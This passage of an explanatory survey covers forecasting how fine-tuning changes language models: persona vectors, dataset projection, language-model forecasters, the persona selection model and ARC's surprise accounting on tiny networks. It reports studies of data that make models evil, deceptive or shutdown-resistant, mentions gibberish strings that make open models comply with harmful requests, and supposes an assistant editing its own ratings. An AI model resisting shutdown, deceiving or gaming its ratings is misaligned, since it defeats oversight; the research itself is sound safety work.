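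Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to a model's activations made the model show the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the whole procedure for finding a vector can run automatically once someone has written a description of the trait.

Chen and colleagues then used the vectors in two ways that are easy to confuse, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) distinguishes them. First, they reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a vector and how much the model showed the trait afterwards. This is useful for monitoring, but one can measure the movement only after fine-tuning. Second, they proposed projecting the training data onto the vector to flag suspicious datasets before training.

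The projection compares the answer in the training data with the answer that the model would have given anyway:

score = v · (activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer)

The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, as in the French recipe example. Suppose that activations have two entries, that answers given under an "evil" instruction average (3, 2), and that answers given under the opposite instruction average (0, −2). The difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, which is 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a dataset with three examples:

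| Training example | Activation on the training answer | Activation on the model's own answer | Projections onto v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 3.6 and 1.4 | 2.2 |
| A villain's speech for a novel | (3, 3) | (2, 3.5) | 4.2 and 4.0 | 0.2 |
| A soup recipe | (1, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) | 1.8 and 1.7 | 0.1 |

The villain's speech lies furthest along the evil direction, but the model would have written an equally villainous one, so it has little to learn from the example. The medical advice differs much more from what the model would have written. The dataset's average score is 0.83, nearly all of it from the medical advice. A quicker version of the method skips the model's own answers and uses only the projections of the training answers, so it would wrongly identify the villain's speech as the main danger.

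### Testing the projection by retraining

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets, covering extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths solutions, each with half good examples and half bad. They ranked the examples by score, removed either the highest or the lowest, fine-tuned a model on the rest and had a language model rate how evil or sycophantic the fine-tuned model was.

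They compared the projections with two slower methods that use gradients to estimate how much each example contributes to a behaviour. Training on the highest-ranked tenth or fifth of a dataset could make a model much more evil than training on all of it. With the insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on a highly ranked subset gave a score about ten times as high.

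The projections did well on medical advice and opinions, where they beat standard influence functions, one of the gradient methods. They were much less reliable on the faulty maths, where the quick version sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The other gradient method, which Kowal and colleagues developed, did best on all the datasets but took about 20 times as long as the quick projection and eight times as long as the full one.

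The mathematics gives a reason for this pattern. If we leave out a correction for the curvature of the error, the effect of one training example on a trait is roughly

effect ≈ v · M · g,

where g is the change that the example calls for in the activations on its own text. The matrix M describes how a change on that text carries over to the text on which we later test the model. As Kowal and colleagues show, the projection amounts to dropping M, or in other words assuming that the change carries over unaltered. But whether a lesson about code carries over to a question about money is exactly what made emergent misalignment surprising. The projection should therefore do best when the training and test texts are similar, and worst in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

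Results on ordinary data were more encouraging. Kowal and colleagues trained a base model on a public collection of conversations, of which 2 to 3% were toxic. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they kept only the 5% of conversations that the quick projection ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 on instructions and only 0.8 on evil. The difference in evil scores is small in absolute terms, and a simple filter might also catch toxic conversations.

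*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to forecast both the direction and the size of the change. The method averages the model's activations over the candidate data, adds this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions before fine-tuning, and records the answers. In a task about pandas, it predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would show the behaviour in 23.2% of answers after fine-tuning, but the true figure was 63.4%. The method correctly predicted a large increase, which searches for keywords and related meanings missed entirely, but it underestimated the rate by nearly two thirds.

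A simple alternative to all these methods is to fine-tune the model and test it. For one model in the panda task, the forecast took about seven minutes on a single processor and the fine-tuning took about 42. At that scale, a developer might reasonably prefer to fine-tune and test. A forecast is more valuable when the training run is large or when there are thousands of candidate datasets to choose from.

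### Asking a language model to read the data

A projection should be compared with the obvious method, which is to have someone read the data and predict how it will change the model. Reading needs no access to activations, and a language model can do it cheaply.

For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will fine-tuning this model on this dataset make it more deceptive?" (Chen Yueh-Han, the first author, is not the Chen of *Persona Vectors*.) The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. For the test, the researchers held out the five most capable models together with datasets that the forecasters hadn't seen. The answer was yes in about 22% of test cases.

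Leading language models did badly when they simply read 100 training examples and gave a probability. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers got 0.801 by splitting up the task. An AI agent searched the whole dataset for anything that might corrupt a model, and a language model used its report to rate how coherently the data pushed towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple formula then combined four numbers:

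- the rating for the misbehaviour in question
- the highest rating for any misbehaviour
- how often that misbehaviour had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how often the target model showed it before training

The formula relied almost entirely on the highest rating, so the most useful information for forecasting whether a model would become deceptive was how strongly the data pushed towards any kind of bad behaviour. We would expect this if fine-tuning strengthens a generally bad character, and Chen and colleagues included the highest rating because of earlier work on misaligned personas. This may be the clearest practical use of the persona idea so far, even though the forecaster never looks inside the model.

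The forecasts are for multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation. Models trained on a public dataset filtered using the researchers' ratings usually did better on the multiple-choice test. In longer, open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Ye and colleagues made the task deliberately hard by automatically searching for datasets that looked like ordinary training data but had side effects that language models failed to predict from reading them. The search produced 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples, for eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed and recommending self-harm. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

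In a test on 64 of these datasets, 21 machine learning researchers chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, because most datasets cause several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

Because 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. If only the behaviour the search was aiming for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The language model evidently picks up something in the data that people mostly miss. But these datasets came from a search for surprising cases, so the low human score doesn't show how well researchers would do on a typical dataset.

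We don't yet know whether a projection predicts better than a good reader of the training data. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues included persona vectors in their comparisons. The method in *From Data to Behavior* outperformed text-based methods, but those were much weaker than a leading language model. Ye and colleagues' collection would be a good place to settle the question, because they used small open models whose activations anyone can record.

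Even a perfect reader of the training data would sometimes predict wrongly, because some datasets had their effect in one fine-tuning run and not in the next, and effects also varied between models. Ye and colleagues searched for the datasets using a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. For the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, this fell to 53%. The effects seem to come mostly from the data, but those that are hardest to predict depend more on the particular model.

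### Selecting among characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize the idea behind these results. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, one can forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

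The rule fits the insecure code well. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, or at least not a careful professional, whereas someone who writes the same code for a security course is being helpful. The rule also fits an odder result from Betley and colleagues, in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as though it were in the nineteenth century, stating, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The people who used those names mostly lived in that century.

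A related technique, inoculation prompting, follows the same logic. If the developer rewrites the training requests to ask openly for insecure code, the model learns from the same answers without becoming broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

Marks and colleagues published their post after all these results were known, and they don't claim that the idea is new. Later experiments are a better test, and their results are mixed. Nadaf contrasts the view that a model infers who is speaking with the view that broad misalignment is an accidental by-product of learning a narrow task. If inference is involved, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of bad character than the same amount of bad advice on one, since an incompetent doctor may still be honest about money.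 Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects did produce more misalignment, and that neither variety alone nor a simple merging of the four changes could fully explain the increase.

The same study failed to reproduce the contrast that the principle explains best. Models that Nadaf trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the code with an educational explanation did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. This may be noise, since the rates are low and the model is fairly small, but the difference is the opposite of what the principle predicts.

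There is also evidence that inoculation prompting can hide a problem instead of preventing it. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained this way seemed fine on general tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts resembling their training data. On the simplest reading of the principle, a model that learned only to follow instructions should not do that. One could say that the model had learned to play a character who behaves badly in particular settings, but that would be an explanation made after the result.

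This flexibility is the main weakness of the principle, because nearly any dataset fits several characters. Bad medical advice could come from a malicious person, a sarcastic one or a fool, and these would answer the next question differently. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd and satirical answers, and had a more active direction for sarcasm in fiction, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. It makes sense that ridiculous advice would suggest a joker, but the researchers noticed the match afterwards, and a forecaster would have to name the character before training.

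Ye and colleagues' datasets are even harder, because it isn't clear what sort of person would answer a series of everyday questions and then be crushed by criticism. A defender of the principle could say that the datasets contain clues too faint for people to notice, and GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score gives this some support. But if we can find out which character a dataset implies only by training on it, we can use the principle to explain the result but not to predict it.

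Other researchers think selection is at most part of what happens. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data also damages a model's general ability to simulate characters. If so, some misaligned behaviour may not come from any coherent character, and asking what kind of character would write the training data would be the wrong way to forecast it.

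Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that look unlike any human character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and some open models comply with harmful requests when the prompt includes a particular string of gibberish. They attribute such cases to limits or bugs in the model, which portrays the character badly, as an author might. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the principle hard to refute unless someone can specify beforehand which oddities count as bugs. They also acknowledge that researchers may find human-like representations mainly because those are the easiest to interpret. They are unsure whether a model could have goals that don't belong to any character.

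These principles make some predictions that could fail. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its hidden instructions secret. The developer could train it to reply either that it doesn't know what the instructions are or that it can't reveal them. Both replies protect the secret, but only the first is a lie, so the principle predicts that training on the first will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. To test this, a developer could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on each reply, and compare how often they lie on unrelated questions.

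## Very small networks: counting how much surprise an explanation removes

A researcher who can choose the Assistant's character after seeing what a model does can explain almost any result. To compare explanations fairly, we need a way to count such choices against them. Jacob Hilton proposed one, called surprise accounting, in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The center (ARC) is a research organisation that wants to verify how neural networks will behave in untested situations. Surprise accounting needs so much detail that ARC's worked examples are all tiny circuits and networks.

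### Paying for an explanation in bits

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Guessing one coin flip correctly is worth one bit, and guessing ten in a row is worth ten. Surprise accounting adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first amount covers whatever the researcher had to choose or check. If she checks whether a weight is positive when it was equally likely to be negative, she adds one bit. The second amount covers anything the network does that would still be unlikely if the explanation were true.

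Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 questions about whether an English word is plural. Without an explanation, each correct answer is as surprising as a correct guess of a coin flip, so the total surprise is 1,000 bits. A researcher works out from the weights that the network tests whether the word ends in "s", which takes her 30 checks, each with even odds. This rule gives the right answer for 990 words but fails for ten, such as "glass" and "mice", which the network still gets right.

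If she now expects each answer to follow the rule with 99% probability, the 990 ordinary answers carry 0.0145 bits each and the ten exceptions carry 6.64 bits each, or 81 bits altogether. She might then find that the network treats words ending in "ss" as singular, which takes another 10 bits to state and explains six of the ten exceptions. Or she might instead claim that the network has stored all 1,000 answers separately.

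| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Words ending in "s" are plural | 30 | 81 | 111 |
| The same, except for words ending in "ss" | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| A list of all the answers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The list leaves nothing unexplained, but stating it takes as much information as it removes in surprise. It could still be the best explanation of a different network, one trained on 1,000 answers chosen by coin flips. That network could only have memorised the answers, so no shorter explanation would exist.

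ARC stops looking and considers the network fully understood once the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the possible weights. The number of bits of optimisation is hard to know exactly, but it can't be larger than the number of bits that the weights take up.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR. Because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, this reduces the total, explanation plus remaining surprise, to 107.25 bits. A pattern in the NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe and removes only slightly more surprise than that, so the total becomes 107.17. A further pattern in the AND and OR gates takes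 7 bits and then shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. One of the two must always be TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total drops to 23. Someone who judged each step only by how much it immediately reduced the total might have stopped at the NOT gates.

These bit counts depend on what else the researcher thinks was possible. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but four if it could have been any of the 16 two-input gates. Nobody has settled how to choose the alternatives. The choice matters little when two explanations differ by hundreds of bits, but it could decide a close case.

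### Proving that a network finds the largest number

A formal proof leaves less room to argue about what an explanation has achieved. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward block. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

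To do this, each network's head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47.

The most obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. The network must get the sequence 50, 20, 7, 31 right if it gets all the simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers right, such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use the explanation of what the head does, and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

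| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use the account of the head | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, but combine the errors more crudely | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many more numbers one would have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that those with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to give shorter proofs. They conclude that shorter proofs require and provide more understanding.

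This is partly true by construction, because a proof that treats many cases alike needs fewer checks and leaves fewer numbers to measure. Comparing different networks using proofs of the same length is more informative. Some proofs assume that the head's attention depends on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. The more closely a network fit this assumption, the higher the accuracy the researchers could usually guarantee. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

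The shortest proofs make poor forecasts, though. The 70.2% guarantee leaves room for a nearly perfect network to be wrong up to 30% of the time. The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.001. If their directions are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof must allow for the case where they all point the same way, which gives a total of 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless.

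### Estimating instead of proving

ARC concluded that proofs won't work for large networks, because it is very hard to prove that thousands of leftover effects don't combine into a large one. It proposes assuming that they don't until someone points out a pattern. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π: nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate as long as nobody knows of a pattern. Such an estimate can be wrong, and researchers should revise it if they find more structure.

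Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a similar network that picks the largest of ten numbers. Wu estimated the average probability the network gives to the right answer, treating many of its internal quantities as independent. The estimate was 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990. Anyone who knew the network was well trained would have guessed something close to 1, so Wu also made 100 worse networks by adding random noise to the weights. The estimates followed these networks' real performance but were on average 2.5 percentage points too high. Wu strongly suspects that the explanation would take more bits than surprise accounting allows, so a good estimate doesn't imply full understanding.

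The obvious alternative to any such estimate is to run the network on random inputs and count the mistakes. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random inputs give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted sampling as its standard of comparison in *Competing with sampling* (2025). An estimate from the weights and an explanation should be at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always exists and needn't be much longer than the description of the network itself.

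The estimate also has to be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not defined exactly. Roughly, the method can never rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the first 100 inputs tried all give 1. Sampling would estimate an average of 1, whereas a mechanistic method would count only those 100 inputs and estimate 0.0001 until there was a reason to expect the same from the rest.

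This would probably be far worse than sampling in this case, but it has an advantage when events are too rare to sample. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. With sampling, it would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability, using a few million runs in total, and multiply the results.

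ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the network. A computer program would use them to make the forecast. So even complete success wouldn't give researchers general principles they could apply in their heads to the next model.

### Networks with random weights

Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) met ARC's standard on untrained networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, consists only of feed-forward layers. The researchers calculate the average of each layer's activations, how much they vary and how they vary together, then use these statistics to calculate the same ones for the next layer, without running inputs through the network.

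A single neuron shows why this can save work. If its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives its average output after a ReLU as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average from 100 random samples would typically give an error of about 0.06.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The researchers prove that the method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough, but they don't know whether any method can match sampling in very deep networks.

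The method did especially well on rare events. With as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same budget would usually produce no such events, giving an estimate of zero.

Random weights make this much easier because the leftover effects are unrelated. Training selects weights that work together, so the assumption that these effects are unrelated may fail exactly where a network has learned something. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a contest to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest still uses random networks, but AIcrowd, which organises it with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

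### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

*AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC offers them as tests for anyone trying to understand networks completely. It has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand. Its two neurons end up holding

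max(0, second − first) and max(0, first − second).

For the numbers 3 and 5, the two neurons hold 2 and 0. The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. The scores are therefore 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

ARC divides the possible inputs into six regions. In two of them, the trained network compares versions of the two numbers that are distorted by about 1 part in 2,000. It should therefore make mistakes only when the numbers are nearly equal, about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation takes about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, so it considers this network fully understood.

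The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every case, and its method was roughly as efficient as sampling.

The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. Some of them keep track of the largest number so far with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, for example, leaving out 9 lowers the maximum to 7. ARC then built its own 22-neuron network on this idea, and it was right 99% of the time.

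ARC still doesn't count this as an explanation of the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the description of the first five is only approximate. Above all, ARC can't use what it knows to calculate the 95.3%. It has openly challenged other researchers to match the efficiency of sampling on this network, and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

Readers of the post have since described more of the neurons. One reader found that the network was always right when every input except the two largest was zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. This is useful, but it doesn't meet ARC's challenge, which is to derive the accuracy from the weights rather than by running the network.

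### Whether an explanation helps someone predict

*Simulatability* is a looser measure of an explanation, based on how much it helps a person or another model predict a network's outputs. Researchers can give the explanation to one group and not to another, show both groups the same new inputs, and compare their predictions. They don't have to account for every weight, so they can use this test on a network of any size.

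The two measures can give opposite results. In the plural example, someone who knows English and expects the network to be right would predict all 1,000 answers correctly without any explanation. If they relied on the "ends in s" rule instead, they would get ten wrong. The rule removes 889 bits of surprise but makes this person's predictions worse. Simulatability depends on what the predictor already knows, so an explanation scores well only if it reveals something the predictor wouldn't have expected. For forecasting, this is partly an advantage, because developers most need warning of unexpected behaviour.

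However, a high score doesn't show that anyone has understood a mechanism. An explanation such as "this model often gets long sums wrong" could improve people's predictions even if whoever wrote it had only read the model's old outputs. Under ARC's rules, that explanation would count as extrapolation from samples.

Recent results give little evidence that looking inside a model raises such scores. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading activations, but the agents' predictions didn't improve. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionary descriptions were almost as useful for prediction when the dictionary's entries were nearly random.

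### From 432 parameters to billions

On a pessimistic reading, AlgZoo suggests that large language models will be very hard to understand completely. These models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so understanding one completely would include understanding how it does tasks like this. A model with 4 billion parameters is about ten million times as large as the network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could not fully explain. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

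Size may not be the best guide to difficulty, though. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed has far more than 432 parameters, yet rotation explains nearly all of its behaviour. Its task had a neat mathematical solution, and it perhaps had more room to implement it. ARC's handmade network uses 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't contain a copy of the handmade design. Some tiny networks may be hard to interpret because they have little room for what they must represent, and the same would be true of language models if they store more features than they have dimensions.

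A better reply is that most forecasts need much less than full understanding. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that "@@" would disrupt a Claude model's line breaks when they understood only a few of its attention heads. ARC itself cares more about estimating the probability of rare events than about understanding for its own sake, and says that partial success at estimating them could have practical benefits. The talk *Low probability estimation* covers earlier work on more complicated models and reports that methods using the network's internals did better than naive sampling.

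This reply works better for some forecasts than for others. Knowing how one component works can be enough to predict that a particular input will cause trouble. But an estimate of how often a model will go wrong also has to cover the parts that nobody understands. In the 432-parameter network, ARC's account of five neurons wasn't enough to predict the error rate even on ordinary inputs.

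## From today's networks to future ones: the argument and its critics

The Alignment Research Center wants explanations complete enough to replace testing. Many interpretability researchers hope, more modestly, to learn general facts about how networks develop and use them to predict what the next model will do, much as an engineer uses what she knows about steel to estimate how much load a new bridge can carry.

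Nanda's 2022 list of reasons for doing interpretability, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, includes this hope as "better prediction of future systems". He compares the principles to scientific laws and expects them to support extrapolation much as scaling laws do, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training. His example is the sudden formation of induction heads, which showed that models may gain abilities quickly. A small discussion group ranked this entry seventh of the 19 it rated, behind entries such as auditing models for deception, though Nanda calls the ratings "very off-the-cuff". The entry is only a few lines long, so readers have to supply most of the argument themselves.

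### What has to be true

The argument seems to need four claims:

1. Different trained networks share regularities.
2. Whatever causes these regularities will still be at work in future networks.
3. The regularities affect behaviour that developers care about.
4. Researchers can discover them early enough for developers to act.

There is good evidence that networks share regularities. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, collect cases in which networks resemble each other more than their designs would suggest. For example, diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture, produced nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures were quite different. And as language models improved, their internal representations became more similar to those of image models. However, Simon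 and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which this convergence depended crucially on how similarity was measured.

The regularities also have to be described at the right level. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) discuss a study by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The overall mechanisms stayed the same, but the neurons involved changed considerably. A researcher can therefore expect a new model to have some heads that continue repeated sequences, but can't assume they will be in the same place. Even the overall mechanism can vary, as it did in the networks that added numbers by the clock or the pizza method.

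Whether a regularity will persist depends on its cause, so researchers who don't know the cause can't tell which change in training will end it. If networks resemble each other because they learn from the same kind of data, the resemblance should survive a new architecture, but it may not if it comes from the transformer's layout. Simon and colleagues report evidence for several causes. In some simplified networks the resemblance follows from the law of large numbers, and in networks with only linear layers it follows from the way gradient descent works. In more realistic cases they think it may ultimately come from the data. Researchers traced the circle of months, for example, to the seasonal pattern in ordinary text.

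### Deciding between theories of a model's goals

One reader of Nanda's list made the argument more specific, suggesting that interpretability could help decide between existing, competing theories of how networks generalise and acquire something like values.

Suppose a company rewards an assistant for helpful answers about programming, medicine and customer complaints. One theory is that the network acquires a single goal, such as getting high ratings, and pursues it everywhere. Another is that it acquires many narrower tendencies that different situations activate. Both theories fit everything the assistant did during training. But if the assistant later finds a way to edit its own ratings, the single-goal theory predicts that it will, while under the other theory the outcome depends on which tendencies the situation activates. Evidence from inside the network might favour one theory before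 anyone gives the assistant that opportunity.

The same proposal covers individual rewards. When a developer rewards an agent for writing a particular line of code, the update might strengthen a habit of writing clear code, a habit of pleasing whoever is watching, or both. If researchers knew which of these such updates usually strengthen, they could partly predict an agent's behavior before training it.

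I find this version more promising than the general one because researchers wouldn't have to explain a whole network, only find something about which the two theories make different predictions. The bracket experiments did this on a small scale, using attention heads to predict which of two rules a model had learned. They also show how the approach can fail, since some models followed a third rule that nobody had proposed. And it is much less clear what a single goal would look like in a network's activations than what tracking misplaced brackets looks like.

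### Whether anyone predicted anything in advance

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, published a long attack on Nanda's list in August 2023. He objected that researchers usually discover a phenomenon by watching what models do, and look inside only afterwards. He thinks that even in Nanda's own example, anyone could have found the jump in training by measuring the model's error and periodically asking it to repeat a random string. In his view, looking inside added only the fact that certain heads form at the same time. Researchers also noticed grokking before they reverse-engineered a network that showed it. Segerie suggests that people who want to know what future systems will do would learn more from the latest conference papers.

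Segerie is right about the order of discovery, but he overlooks what researchers did next. By 2022 Olsson and colleagues had used their account of induction heads to predict that a one-layer model with mixed keys would show the jump. A record of past behaviour gives no reason to expect this. A few weeks after Segerie's attack, Varma and colleagues published their prediction of ungrokking and experiments confirming it. Both cases are counterexamples, though they involve very small networks. The line-length study partly answers him for larger models. Its forecast about "@@" concerned a commercial model but covered only one narrow behaviour.

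Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie that people can rarely describe the benefits of fundamental research beforehand. He offered no list of successful forecasts, but said nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He thinks we should instead look for deep problems, striking phenomena and quick feedback from experiments, and that interpretability has all of these. He also called it the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, although he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

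Segerie answered that one could defend almost any research programme this way, by appealing to unforeseeable breakthroughs. That is a little unfair, since many programmes offer no quick feedback. Galileo had good reasons to study the planets even if he couldn't have said what would come of it, and Ngo's argument likewise supports doing the research. But it gives much weaker support to the claim that the research will help us forecast future models.

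Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended interpretability differently, mainly as a source of new tools. A tool might, for example, find out which considerations a model's answer depends on, so that other methods can test them. He likes to try such tools on practical tasks, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task. He said he wouldn't be doing basic interpretability research if his goal were principled understanding. He doesn't think prediction is impossible, since he was one of the researchers who predicted ungrokking. In a later note on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda says he largely agrees with Ngo and Shah. This doesn't commit him to much about forecasting, since neither defended the list's entry on prediction in detail.

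Knowledge of mechanisms has also influenced the design of new networks. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which process text without the attention heads of a transformer. If looking up an earlier token is important for predicting text, a model without attention needs another way to do it. This seems to me a better example for Nanda's argument than the jump itself, because researchers applied what they had learned from one kind of network to another that they were still designing.

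### Whether complex systems can be explained from their parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They blame a flawed foundational assumption, that one can explain a complex system by working upwards from its parts.

A very simple system shows why this can fail. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

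new x = 4 × x × (1 − x).

Starting from 0.3, the number after ten steps is about 0.04, but starting from 0.301, it is about 0.62. Even someone who knew the rule perfectly couldn't predict the number after 20 steps without knowing the starting point very precisely. An AI agent that browses the web may be similarly sensitive, because opening a different page early on can change everything it reads and does afterwards. Some critics go further and argue that there may be no quicker way to find out what such an agent will do in an environment than to run it there.

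But the same rule is predictable on average, since the long-run average of x is 0.5 from nearly any starting point. Physicists likewise predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of neural networks to work like this and to leave out detail on purpose, because a theory that kept every detail would be of little use, like a map as large as the world. Biderman and colleagues similarly point out that genetics and thermodynamics successfully describe processes full of chance.

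This is a good defence of general principles, but not necessarily of circuits. If the useful laws concern averages over many parts, tracing individual attention heads may be the wrong way to find them. But interpretability researchers also study larger patterns, such as the "toxic persona" direction. It is closer to a temperature than to a molecule, because a single number summarises a tendency that affects answers on many subjects. Also, unlike in a gas, one component of a network may matter far more than the rest. In the line-length study, a few heads that attended to the wrong symbol were enough to spoil the count.

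Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the field has provided no insight is therefore too strong. Their objection is strongest for agents, and especially for safety, where people often care about a rare, specific action. Knowing that the average behaviour is fine doesn't rule out such an action, just as knowing that x averages 0.5 doesn't tell us when it will next exceed 0.99.

### Studying training instead of the finished network

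Another group of critics agrees that general principles exist but would look for them in the training process. Simon and colleagues propose a theory called *learning mechanics*, in which gradients move a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move objects through physical space. Nothing about training is hidden, since researchers know the exact rule for each step and can record every weight along the way, but the process is hard to understand because it has so many interacting parts.

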